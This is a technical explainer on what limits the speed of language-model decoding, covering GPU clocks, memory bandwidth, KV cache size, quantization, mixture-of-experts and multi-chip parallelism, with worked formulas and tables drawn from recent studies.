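At the top of the range, raising the clock from 1,590 MHz to 1,980 MHz changed decoding speed by less than 0.1% in the median case and increased power use by about 9%. Speed was limited by how fast the parameters arrived from memory, not by heat. With one request, the chip drew only about 150–215 watts for outputs of this length, well below its 700-watt rating.

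The GPU also waited between operations because the software launched each one separately. At the normal clock rate and this output length, the GPU was busy less than half the time. When a lower clock rate made an operation take longer, the extra time shortened the gaps between operations. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that software without these gaps would respond differently to changes in clock rate.

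*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured how much time such gaps can waste. When the language model Qwen-2.5-7B generated text for a single user on an H100, each token took 14.83 milliseconds. Launching the operations as one prepared sequence cut this to 11.78 milliseconds, which raised serial speed by 26%, from about 67 to 85 tokens per second, without changing the GPU's clock. On the L4, a slower chip, the same change gained only 3% because the computing took much longer than the gaps.

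Larger and busier systems have less room to lower the clock without losing speed. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, tested models with 235 and 480 billion parameters on Nvidia B200 chips that served dozens of requests at once. Prefill time followed the core clock closely. Decoding speed barely changed near the top of the clock range but fell sharply at lower settings. A very low clock setting for decoding cut power by 37% but also cut tokens per second by 31–33%. Kim, Yoo and colleagues work for a company that sells a power controller, but the pattern agrees with the other experiments. Ma and colleagues also found that the clock mattered more in large batches when outputs were long. With 16 or more requests and outputs of 16,000 tokens, the standard-attention models needed 1,590 MHz to stay within 5% of full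 speed.

One experiment reports a much weaker effect than the others. In *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling*, Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic (2025) tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on another Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. They lowered the core clock setting from 2,842 to 180 MHz and left the memory clock unchanged. Decoding time changed by about 1% or less, and prefill slowed by only 7–26% on average, depending on the batch size. Energy use fell by 42% on average.

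The decoding result fits the general pattern, but the prefill result is hard to accept as reported. Prefill depends on the arithmetic units, so it should take far longer if they run 16 times slower. The prompts were short, averaging at most about 340 tokens, so the chip may have spent much of prefill waiting too. The chip also may not have run at 180 MHz. In one case the 32-billion-parameter model finished 36.5% sooner at 960 MHz than at 2,842 MHz, which waiting for memory does not explain. The experiment is decent evidence that decoding depends little on the core clock, but weak evidence about how low the clock can go.

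### Energy, memory clocks and whole answers

The lowest clock rate is not always the most economical. Kim and colleagues write a chip's power as a constant part plus a part that grows faster than the clock rate. For work limited by the arithmetic units, time is proportional to 1/f, so under the cube law

energy = power × time ∝ (A + B f³) × 1/f = A/f + B f²

where A and B are constants for the chip. At low clock rates the first term is large, because the constant power runs for longer. At high clock rates the second term dominates. Hu and colleagues measured this U-shaped curve for both parts of the model and in both phases. Attention usually used the least energy at a lower clock rate than the feed-forward part did, with an average gap of 429 MHz.

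Operators can use this to save energy without making users wait too long. *DualScale* (Basit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) served Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 16 H100 chips, with prefill and decoding on separate chips. It cut energy use by up to 39% for prefill and 48% for decoding while staying within its limits on delay. Most of the saving came from choosing the number of chips for each phase and a suitable base clock rate. Adjusting the clock as demand changed added ten percentage points for prefill but only three for decoding.

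Clock speed can matter more on small devices. *Dissecting the Impact of Mobile DVFS Governors on LLM Inference Performance* (2025) examined the software that sets clock rates on mobile devices. The GPU looked underused during decoding, so this software set its clock rate too low, which slowed the model and wasted energy.

Raising the memory clock has a less predictable effect than one might expect when a model is waiting for memory. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) changed only the memory clock on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for devices such as robots. The typical delay changed by 45% for one task and by 9% in the opposite direction for another. In some combinations of chip, clock setting and software, a faster memory clock made the task slower. These tests do not establish what would happen with a large language model in a data centre, where the memory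 usually already runs at its full rated speed.

The time a faster core clock saves on a complete answer depends mainly on how much the model reads compared with how much it writes. In experiments by Maliakel and colleagues, prefill took about 11% of the time when the model handled one request at a time. If doubling the clock halved that part and left decoding unchanged, the answer would arrive about 5% sooner. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens in reply to a short question would gain even less. But if a user asks for a one-word verdict on a long report, nearly all of the wait is prefill, and doubling the clock could cut it substantially.

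## Reading the model from memory for every token

A faster clock does little for decoding because the chip spends most of each step waiting for data. To write a token, a model multiplies the numbers that represent the current token by the weights of each layer in turn. The weights of a large model take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes and sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. The processor's main cache holds only about 60 megabytes on an H100 NVL, a version of Nvidia's H100. By the time the last layer finishes, other weights have replaced the first layer's weights in the cache, so the chip has to fetch the first layer's weights again for the next token.

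The chip also has to read the *KV cache*, which holds the model's record of the text so far. For every token, the attention part of each layer produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model writes a new token, attention compares that token's query (a third list) with all the earlier keys. The closer a key matches, the more its value contributes. Saving the keys and values avoids recalculating them, but the chip has to read them at every step.

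The arithmetic takes far less time than the reading. An H100 NVL can do about 214 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte. Decoding for one user needs only about one operation per byte, since a 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) found that the chip's large matrix multiplications ran at 73–97% of the peak rate when it processed new prompts, but at only 6.5–12.7% when it decoded for one to eight users. Even the lower figures overstate the useful work, because the H100's matrix units handle 64 rows of numbers at a time and each user supplies one. With a single user, the other 63 rows are padding.

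### The speed limit of one chip

Erdil gives a formula for the simplest case, in which one chip runs a model that uses all its weights for every token and the text so far is short:

token latency = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

where

- p is the number of bytes each weight takes up
- N is the number of parameters
- B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second
- b is the batch size, the number of users the chip serves in one pass
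- C is the chip's arithmetic rate in FLOP/s

The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic, which takes two operations per weight for each user. The formula uses the larger term because the chip can calculate with some weights while it fetches the next ones.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on an H100 with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). The reading time is

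70 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second) = 21 milliseconds

which allows 48 tokens per second. The chip can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic for one user takes 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore busy for about 0.3% of the time.

Doubling the chip's FLOP/s would cut the arithmetic time to 0.035 milliseconds, but each token would still take 21 milliseconds. Doubling the memory bandwidth would cut the time per token to 10.4 milliseconds, which is 96 tokens per second.

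### How many users can share one reading

The chip can use each weight it fetches for every user in the batch. Reading and arithmetic take equally long when p × N ÷ B = 2 × N × b ÷ C. Solving for the batch size gives

b = p × C ÷ (2 × B) = 1 × 1,979 × 10¹² ÷ (2 × 3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 295

The number of parameters cancels out, so this balanced batch size is the same for small and large models. A single user gets 48 tokens per second. With 295 users, each still gets 48, and the chip produces about 14,000 in total. With 590 users, the arithmetic takes 42 milliseconds, so each user gets only 24 tokens per second and the total stays the same.

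At 16 bits per weight, the balanced batch size equals C ÷ B. Ma and colleagues put this ratio at about 206 for the H200, which has more bandwidth than the H100. The ratio is 281 for Nvidia's B200 and 313 for Google's TPU v7, calculated from the specifications in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

In practice, a single H100 could not hold 295 conversations with this model. Its memory holds 80 gigabytes (GB), and the weights take up 70. If the model has the same attention design as Llama 3 70B, a KV cache for about 4,000 tokens takes up 1.3 GB, leaving room for about seven conversations. Even if the memory were large enough, reading 295 such caches would add about 118 milliseconds to each pass. Conversations share the weights, but each has its own cache, so a larger batch does not reduce the cache-reading time per conversation.

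### What a long context costs

The cache grows in proportion to the text. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 counts keys and values, and a KV head is one set of keys and values within a layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 KV heads of 128 numbers, so at 16 bits each token adds about 0.33 megabytes. The table shows the effect on the example above for one user, on a chip with the H100's bandwidth and enough memory to hold everything.

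| Length of text (tokens) | KV cache | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.3 GB | 21 ms | 47 |
| 32,000 | 10.7 GB | 24 ms | 41 |
| 128,000 | 42.9 GB | 34 ms | 30 |
| 1 million | 344 GB | 123 ms | 8 |

Decoding can slow down by more than the increase in data read from memory. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* tested Mistral-7B for a single user at several text lengths. Going from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens adds only about 13% to the bytes the chip has to read for each token, but the measured times imply that each token took about 1.4 times as long on an H100 and 2.4 times as long on the slower L4. The tests used ordinary PyTorch software, which probably read the cache much less efficiently than it read the weights.

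### Fewer bits per weight

*Quantization* stores numbers in fewer bits, which reduces p in the formula. Going from 16 bits to 4 should make decoding four times as fast. Patel and Singh consider this a bigger gain than one hardware generation, since Nvidia needed two generations, from the A100 to the B200, to raise bandwidth by about as much.

The actual gain depends heavily on the software. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* compared three 4-bit packages on an L4 GPU running Qwen-2.5-7B for one user. Each token took 62.3 milliseconds with 16-bit weights, 59.4 with bitsandbytes, 45.2 with AWQ and Marlin, and 17.4 with GPTQ and ExLlamaV2. GPTQ with ExLlamaV2 was thus 3.6 times as fast as the 16-bit version, while bitsandbytes was only 5% faster, even though its weights are nearly the same size as GPTQ's. Bitsandbytes converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, which uses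 up most of the time saved.

Software that does its arithmetic in 16 bits also gains less from 4-bit weights when it serves many users. An H100 does about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so with 4-bit weights the balanced batch size falls to about 74. Above that, arithmetic limits the speed and the advantage shrinks until, at 295 users, the 4-bit model is no faster than the 16-bit one.

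*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested how several methods of storing weights in fewer bits affect accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks. The 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, averaged 72.5%. With 4-bit weights, it scored 61.2% after simple rounding and between 70.7% and 73.2% with more careful methods. With 3-bit weights, the scores ranged from 45.7% to 67.1%. A 30-billion-parameter model lost less than a point at 4 bits with every method. The tests used at most 100 questions per benchmark, so differences of a point or two mean little.

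Lian and colleagues also found that quantized models often reason at greater length, which accuracy scores don't measure. With the careful 4-bit methods, the two Qwen models wrote about 4–14% more reasoning tokens on average. One 3-bit version of the small model wrote nearly four times as many. The extra tokens can cancel the gain in speed. A widely used 4-bit program made decoding 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, yet Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to finish one benchmark with 4-bit weights, compared with 285 seconds at 16 bits.

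Training a model to run at low precision seems to avoid much of the loss of accuracy. *ReQAT* (2026) describes a training method for models with 4-bit weights, intermediate results and KV cache. These models matched or exceeded the accuracy of 16-bit models after the same amount of additional training. The method raised throughput by up to 3.9 times, but the speed for a single user may rise less.

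### Using only some of the weights

A *mixture-of-experts* model splits the feed-forward part of each layer into many separate blocks, called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, and for a single user the chip reads only those. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a Chinese model that uses 16 billion of its 552 billion main parameters for each token it writes. At one byte per parameter and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, reading 16 billion parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds, while reading all 552 billion would take 165 milliseconds. The memory still has to hold all the parameters because the next token may need different experts.

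This saving shrinks as more users share the machine, because their tokens need different experts. If the router picks experts at random, Erdil calculates that the share of experts the chip has to read is

1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ

where s is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts per layer, so s is 16. The chip reads about 6% of the experts for one user, 40% for eight users and 87% for 32. Each user's token still needs only a sixteenth of the expert arithmetic, so the balanced batch size is much larger than for an ordinary (dense) model.

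Du, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *BitDecoding-FP4*, timed this model against the smaller, dense Qwen3-4B on an Nvidia B300, with about 256,000 tokens of text. The larger model took 6.66 milliseconds per token and Qwen3-4B took 7.74. The larger model also averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, against 67.7% for Qwen3-4B. The experts account for only part of the speed difference, because at that length the chip spends much of its time on the KV cache.

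Engineers can cut memory reads further by using only part of each selected expert. *Channel Selection for Mixture-of-Experts Decoding Needs No Calibration Data* (2026) reports that this made decoding 1.08 to 1.54 times as fast for three models, with 8,192 to 32,768 tokens of text and batches of one or four. The gain had faded at a batch size of 128.

Whether a mixture of experts lowers quality depends on which dense model it is compared with. In *DECO* (2026), a model that used 20% of its experts on average matched a dense model with the same total number of parameters and the same amount of training data. The largest of these models had only 1.18 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a much smaller share of its weights, so it is probably worse than a dense model of the same total size. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) instead compared models that use the same number of parameters per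 token. With the usual amount of training data, very small mixtures of experts did worse than dense models, but they did better with 5 to 20 times as much.

A mixture of experts also reduces throughput, because the experts that a token does not use still take up memory that could hold users' caches, which forces batches to be smaller. *The qs Inequality* (2026) models a system of 64 GPUs with long texts and finds that memory access takes about six times as long per token for a mixture of experts as for a dense model. That comparison is about how many users the system can serve, and a lone user may still get faster answers from the mixture of experts.

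### A smaller KV cache

In the original transformer design, each query head (one of the parallel comparisons that attention makes) has its own keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set. According to Patel and Singh, this preserves most of a model's quality. At 128,000 tokens, the cache of Llama 2 7B, which has the older design, would take 68.7 GB, five times as much as its weights. The cache of Llama 3 8B, which shares keys and values, would take 17.2 GB.

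DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed list of numbers from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) report in *FengHuang* that this makes the cache up to ten times smaller than in the original design. It also takes more arithmetic, about four times as much for attention in DeepSeek-V3, according to Erdil. This is usually a good trade when the arithmetic units are idle, but arithmetic can become the limit with long texts and many users.

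*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines stronger compression with lower precision. At a million tokens, its cache is about 2% the size of a 16-bit cache with eight KV heads per layer, the design used in the table of text lengths above. With a cache that small, the 70-billion-parameter example would write about 44 tokens per second at that length instead of 8.

Storing the cache in fewer bits also helps if the rounding is careful and the chip can use the rounded values directly. Du and colleagues compared several formats for Qwen3-4B at about 256,000 tokens.

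| Format of the KV cache | Time per token | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.74 ms | 67.7% |
| 8-bit | 5.43 ms | 66.2% |
| 4-bit, standard rounding | 4.63 ms | 59.2% |
| 4-bit, Du and colleagues' method | 4.28 ms | 67.3% |
| 4-bit, TurboQuant | 94.46 ms | 62.6% |

TurboQuant stores the cache in a form the chip must decode with look-up tables, and decoding it took far longer than reading the uncompressed cache. Du and colleagues' method does the attention arithmetic in 4 bits. They found that, on long reasoning texts, standard rounding would turn nearly 90% of the blocks of attention weights into zeros, so the model would ignore the tokens in those blocks. They rescale the numbers to prevent this, and represent each query as the sum of two lists of 4-bit numbers to reduce the rounding error.

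A smaller cache does not always make decoding faster. Du and colleagues also tested Hy4-preview, a 770-billion-parameter model that attends to only 2,048 selected tokens at each step, however long the text is. Their method cut the model's cache for a million-token text from 90 to 34 gibibytes. They report no speed-up, because the chip was already reading little of the cache, but the freed memory could hold more users' texts.

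### Computed ceilings and measured speeds

If a chip produces one token each time it reads the weights, its maximum decoding speed for one user is its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. Patel and Singh calculate these limits for a dense model with 70 billion parameters at 16 and 4 bits. The 8-bit column comes from the same division.

| Chip | Bandwidth | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
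|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 34 | 69 | 137 |
| AMD MI300X | 5.3 TB/s | 38 | 76 | 151 |
| Google TPU v7 | 7.37 TB/s | 53 | 105 | 211 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8.0 TB/s | 57 | 114 | 229 |

The speeds are in tokens per second and don't count the time to read the KV cache. The 16-bit weights do not fit in one H100, so the H100's 16-bit figure assumes enough memory at the same bandwidth. On a phone with 0.077 TB/s of bandwidth, even an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits could not exceed 19 tokens per second.

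Measured speeds can fall far below the ceiling, particularly on chips with fast memory. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Qwen-2.5-7B needed about 13.2 GB of data per token. An H100 could read that in 3.93 milliseconds, which would give 254 tokens per second, but each token took 14.83 milliseconds, so the chip reached only 27% of its ceiling. The L4, which has less than a tenth of the bandwidth, reached 81% of its own.

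The paper attributes the H100's shortfall to the delay in launching each operation, which stays the same however fast the memory is. Its experiment only partly supports this, because launching the operations as one prepared sequence closed little more than a quarter of the gap. The rest of the gap may come from small operations that finish before the memory reaches its full rate, and from inefficient attention software.

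Better software can get much closer to the limit. In *Channel Selection for Mixture-of-Experts Decoding Needs No Calibration Data*, the programs that run the experts for a single user read weights at 83–88% of the rate the GPU's memory could deliver in practice. This result covers only the expert layers, on a GPU with about half the H100's memory bandwidth, so a whole model on faster memory might not do as well.

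NVIDIA's figure of 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B is far above what one B200 could reach by reading the whole model for each token. At 4 bits, the model's weights are about 15.5 GB, which a B200 could read 516 times per second. Several chips must have shared the reading, or the system must have produced more than one token per reading, or both. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Efficient LLM Inference* that hardware designs can easily give one user more than 2,000 tokens per second. They add that the extra bandwidth is wasted unless the delay each time chips exchange results is around a microsecond. They expect that exceeding 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms.

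## Splitting one model across many chips

If eight chips each hold an eighth of a model's weights, they can read the whole model in an eighth of the time one chip would need. But they have to combine their results many times for every token. Each extra chip saves less reading time than the one before, and combining results takes longer with more chips, so beyond some number of chips, adding more makes the model slower.

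### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's answer

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the basic limit on extra processors in 1967. Suppose a program can divide a fraction f of its work among n processors and has to do the rest in sequence. Sotala gives Amdahl's law as

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one processor, and 95 of those minutes are spent on work that can be divided among processors, so f is 0.95. Ten processors cut the 95 minutes to 9.5, so the program takes 14.5 minutes, a speed-up of 6.9. A hundred processors give a speed-up of 16.8, and a thousand give 19.6. The speed-up cannot exceed 20 with any number of processors, because the other five minutes of work cannot be divided.

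John Gustafson answered in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on larger problems. The parallel part of a problem grows as they add data, while the sequential part stays about the same. Suppose the owner of a hundred processors is still willing to wait 100 minutes. The sequential part takes five minutes, and in the other 95 the processors do 9,500 processor-minutes of parallel work. One processor would need 9,505 minutes for this larger job, so by Gustafson's count the speed-up is about 95, although the owner still waits 100 minutes.

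Amdahl's law therefore describes serial speed, while Gustafson's law is closer to describing throughput. Gustafson's argument implies that an operator with more chips can run a larger language model at a tolerable speed. This works best if the larger model is wider, with bigger matrices in each layer. Larger models usually also have more layers, which have to run in order, so the sequential part grows as well.

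Amdahl's formula overestimates the speed-up because it leaves out the time chips spend coordinating. The speed-up it predicts levels off as n grows, but when chips share a language model, the actual speed-up eventually falls.

### Slices of every layer, or whole layers

A model with 80 layers and 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 140 GB of weights. At 3.35 TB/s, a single chip with enough memory would need 41.8 milliseconds to read them for each token, so one user would get 24 tokens per second. An operator with eight such chips can divide the model across them in two ways.

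In *pipeline parallelism*, each chip holds some of the layers, here ten. The first chip runs its ten layers and passes the result to the second, which does the same. Each chip takes 5.2 milliseconds, so passing through all eight again takes 41.8 milliseconds, plus a little for the seven handovers. The first chip cannot start on the same user's next token while the current one is still in the pipeline, because the next token depends on it, but it can start on another user's token. With eight groups of users in the pipeline at once, throughput can be eight times as high, but each user still gets slightly less than 24 tokens per second.

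In *tensor parallelism*, every chip holds a slice of every layer. All eight chips work on the same layer of the same token, and each reads an eighth of that layer's weights, so reading the whole model takes 5.2 milliseconds. Only this arrangement reduces the time needed to generate a single token, because it shortens each step on the critical path. Pipeline parallelism moves the steps to different chips without shortening them.

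Pipelines still help when a model doesn't fit into memory, but Erdil argues that this rarely matters for a fast service on NVIDIA's chips. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 GB of memory, so above about 41 tokens per second it couldn't read all of it for every token anyway. Chips with very little memory are the exception. Davies and colleagues recommend using tensor parallelism as long as it shortens the time per token, then adding pipeline stages for capacity and throughput.

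In mixture-of-experts models, each chip can instead hold whole experts. Each token is sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results are then collected. Erdil finds that this needs much less communication than slicing every matrix across a large group of chips. With a single user, though, a token uses only a few experts per layer, so a few chips do most of the reading while the others wait.

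### How chips add up their results

In a matrix multiplication, each output number is a sum of products. Suppose one output is

3 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 21

and two chips hold half of the weights each. One chip calculates 6 + 4 = 10, and the other calculates 5 + 6 = 11. Neither can start the next step, which needs the total. They first have to exchange their partial sums and add them, an operation called an *all-reduce*.

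Larger groups often do this in a ring. Suppose four chips each have a partial sum for every number in a long list. They treat the list as four parts. Each chip sends one part to its neighbour, which adds its own partial sums and passes the result on. After three hops, each chip has the complete totals for one part of the list. Three more hops carry these totals around the ring, until every chip has the whole list. For R chips,

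all-reduce time = 2 × (R − 1) × time per hop

Erdil puts the time per hop at about one microsecond with the fastest protocol in NVIDIA's communication library, so the four chips need about six microseconds. When they serve one user, the lists are short and nearly all of that time is delay, so links that carry more bytes per second would barely help.

Each exchange takes only six microseconds, but the chips have to repeat it throughout the model. A standard layer has four matrix multiplications in a row. One produces the queries, keys and values, another follows attention, and the feed-forward part has two. With an all-reduce after each multiplication, an 80-layer model needs 320 all-reduces for every token. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for serving language models, points out that a system with only one request has no other work to do during these delays, so they add directly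 to the user's wait.

### The fastest number of chips

A large group does not need every chip in every all-reduce. The operator can cut each weight matrix into a grid, along both its rows and its columns, and then only the chips in one line of the grid have to add up their results. With 25 chips in a five-by-five grid, each all-reduce involves five. In general, N chips need about √N participants. Erdil's simple model of the time per token is therefore

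time per token = L × r × h × 2(√N − 1) + M ÷ N

where

- L is the number of layers
- r is the number of all-reduces per layer
- h is the time per hop
- M is the time that one chip would need to read all the weights

The first term is the time for communication, which grows roughly as the square root of the number of chips. The second is the time for reading memory, which falls as 1/N. At the fastest group size, adding a chip would lengthen the communication by as much as it shortened the reading. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

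L × r × h ÷ √N = M ÷ N²

and so

N = (M ÷ (L × r × h))^(2/3)

With this number of chips, the time per token is

shortest time = 3 × (L × r × h)^(2/3) × M^(1/3) − 2 × L × r × h

For the 70-billion-parameter model, L × r × h is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds, and M is 41.8 milliseconds. The best number of chips is (41.8 ÷ 0.32)^(2/3), or about 26. The shortest time is

3 × 0.32^(2/3) × 41.8^(1/3) − 0.64 = 4.2 milliseconds

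which allows 236 tokens per second.

| Chips | Reading memory | Communication | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 ms | 0 ms | 41.8 ms | 24 |
| 4 | 10.4 ms | 0.6 ms | 11.1 ms | 90 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.4 ms | 156 |
| 16 | 2.6 ms | 1.9 ms | 4.5 ms | 221 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.2 ms | 236 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 5.1 ms | 195 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 |

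The last ten chips before the optimum add only 7% to the speed. By the same formula, about 4,400 chips would be as slow as one, though engineers would replace the ring with a better pattern of links long before that. Slow links reduce speed much more. If the 29 home computers in Sotala's botnet example ran this model and a message took 20 milliseconds, the exchanges alone would take nearly a minute per token.

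Erdil also uses the model to answer a question from earlier theoretical work about how much faster an AI model runs when it is split across more chips. Spreading a matrix multiplication over eight times as many chips cuts each chip's memory and network traffic by a factor of four, which suggests that the AI model should run four times as fast. In the table, going from 8 to 64 chips makes it only 1.25 times as fast, because the delay per exchange rises.

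At the optimal number of chips, reducing the time per hop helps more than speeding up the memory. Doubling the memory bandwidth in the example raises the top speed to about 310 tokens per second, a gain of 31%. Halving the time per hop raises it to about 364, a gain of 54%, and moves the optimum to 41 chips. On a single chip, the time per hop would not affect speed.

Erdil uses the same formula to derive a rule of thumb for how time per token grows with model size. In dense models, the number of layers tends to grow as the fourth root of the number of parameters, so the shortest time per token grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. A model four times as large therefore takes about twice as long per token. Google's measurements of PaLM fit this well. The best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Given the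 time for the smallest version, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

### What the simple model leaves out

The 236 tokens per second figure applies to short texts, because the model leaves out the KV cache and the arithmetic of attention. The model also assumes unlimited network bandwidth, which is reasonable for one user but not for many. With 100 users per chip and 10,000 numbers to add up for each user, Erdil estimates that transmission would add about 16 microseconds to every all-reduce on a server with eight H100s. Over 320 all-reduces, that adds about 5 milliseconds, which is more than the total time per token at the optimum.

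Two other simplifications are less serious. The number of chips does not have to be a whole number, whereas real groups have to divide a model's matrices evenly. Each exchange is also assumed to involve √N chips, although some involve more and others fewer.

The largest omission is probably the fixed cost of starting an all-reduce. For his full model, Erdil took more precise delays from the code of NVIDIA's communication library:

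all-reduce time = 6.8 µs + 1.2 µs × (chips per server − 1) + 10 µs × log₂(number of servers)

Only the chips and servers that take part in the exchange count here. An all-reduce among all eight chips of one server takes 15.2 microseconds, and one among 16 chips in two servers takes 25.2 microseconds. The full model also includes about four microseconds to launch each matrix multiplication and assumes that chips reach 75% of their rated memory bandwidth. In this model, Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights reaches at most 152 tokens per second, on 24 H100s, whereas the simple formula gives a maximum of about 310 tokens per second, on 16 H100s.

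The simple model assumes that chips read no weights during an exchange, which can make its estimate of the time per token too high. Chips could use that time to load the next weights into their caches. A layer of Llama 2 70B is 1.75 GB at 16 bits, which would fit into the combined caches of 35 chips with 50 MB each. If 35 chips did all their reading during the exchanges, the simple formula would give about 3.1 milliseconds per token instead of 4.3.

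Engineers can also shorten the exchanges or remove some of them. *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the delay of an all-reduce by up to 52%. Part of the saving comes from removing the barriers at which each chip waits for all the others, and the network switch does some of the adding. *SPD*, a method from Apple, skips the exchange after attention in some layers. The chips then continue with incomplete sums, which changes the model's output, so the method treats layers differently according to how much skipping the exchange hurts accuracy. PaLM's design runs attention and the feed-forward part of each layer in parallel, which can halve the number of exchanges that must happen one after another. In the 70-billion-parameter example, that would raise the top speed as much as halving the time per hop.

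### NVIDIA's limit study

Davies and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, asked how fast decoding could be if software added no delay of its own. Their model, called LIMINAL, has a similar structure to Erdil's:

time per token = the larger of (computing time) and (memory time) + exposed time

The memory time is the size of the weights and the KV cache divided by the combined bandwidth of the chips. The exposed time is what the chips spend waiting for each other:

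exposed time = layers × exchanges per layer × delay per exchange + pipeline stages × delay per handover

For mixture-of-experts models, it also includes the time lost when some chips have more expert work than others.

LIMINAL assumes three exchanges per layer. Each takes 0.2 microseconds in groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in groups of 16 to 128, the maximum size. A handover between pipeline stages takes 0.1 microseconds. The study's standard chip has 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, and can perform 2.25 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. It is a single large piece of silicon, while a B200 has two and twice the bandwidth, so a group of 128 chips in the study has about as much bandwidth as 64 B200s.

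The result can be checked by hand for Llama-405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers. At 8 bits per parameter, 128 chips with a combined 512 TB/s read the weights in 0.79 milliseconds. The 378 exchanges between chips take another 0.57 milliseconds, for a total of 1.36 milliseconds per token. Computing takes less than 1% of this time. The resulting speed is about 740 tokens per second, close to the study's figure of 776.

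*Serving Intelligence*, a later talk by Sankaralingam, who co-wrote the study, gives nearly the same speeds for Llama-405B but much higher ones for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The table shows the top speed for a single user, in tokens per second. The original study's figures are for a text of about 4,000 tokens.

| Chips | Llama-405B | DeepSeek-V3, original study | DeepSeek-V3, later talk |
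|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86 | 52 | 522 |
| 32 | 290 | 196 | not given |
| 128 | 776 | 661 | 2,400 |

The difference seems to come from how many weights the chips read for each token. The original figures fit a calculation in which they read the entire model, although a single user's token needs only a few of the experts. The later figures fit one in which they read about 61 billion weights, the number Sankaralingam lists as active. DeepSeek itself gives 37 billion, so even the later speeds may be too low. The number of weights read would matter less with 128 chips, because the exchanges take more time than the reading.

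The correction also changes one of the study's conclusions. Davies and colleagues had written that no hardware with this type of memory could reach 1,000 tokens per second on either model with a long text. That still holds for Llama-405B, which reaches 743 tokens per second with 128,000 tokens of text, but the later figure for DeepSeek-V3 is more than twice that limit.

### Faster memory needs faster exchanges

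The study also considers chips with faster memory, assuming 18 TB/s for HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory, and 30 TB/s for memory stacked in layers on the processor. The table applies LIMINAL's equation to Llama-405B on 128 chips with a short text, for three values of the delay per exchange. The results are in tokens per second for a single user.

| Bandwidth per chip | 10 µs per exchange | 1.5 µs per exchange | 0.2 µs per exchange |
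|---|---|---|---|
| 4 TB/s | 220 | 740 | 1,150 |
| 18 TB/s | 250 | 1,350 | 3,980 |
| 30 TB/s | 260 | 1,490 | 5,520 |

At 1.5 microseconds per exchange, raising memory bandwidth from 4 to 18 TB/s makes the model 1.8 times as fast, while going from 18 to 30 TB/s adds only about 10%. Even with infinitely fast memory, the model could not exceed about 1,760 tokens per second, because the exchanges alone take 0.57 milliseconds per token. Davies and colleagues also calculated large gains from doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth and diminishing gains beyond that.

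They also found that cutting the delay to below 2.5 microseconds makes the model substantially faster, and that the gain increases with memory bandwidth. In the table, cutting the delay from 1.5 to 0.2 microseconds makes the model 1.6 times as fast with the slowest memory and 3.7 times as fast with the fastest.

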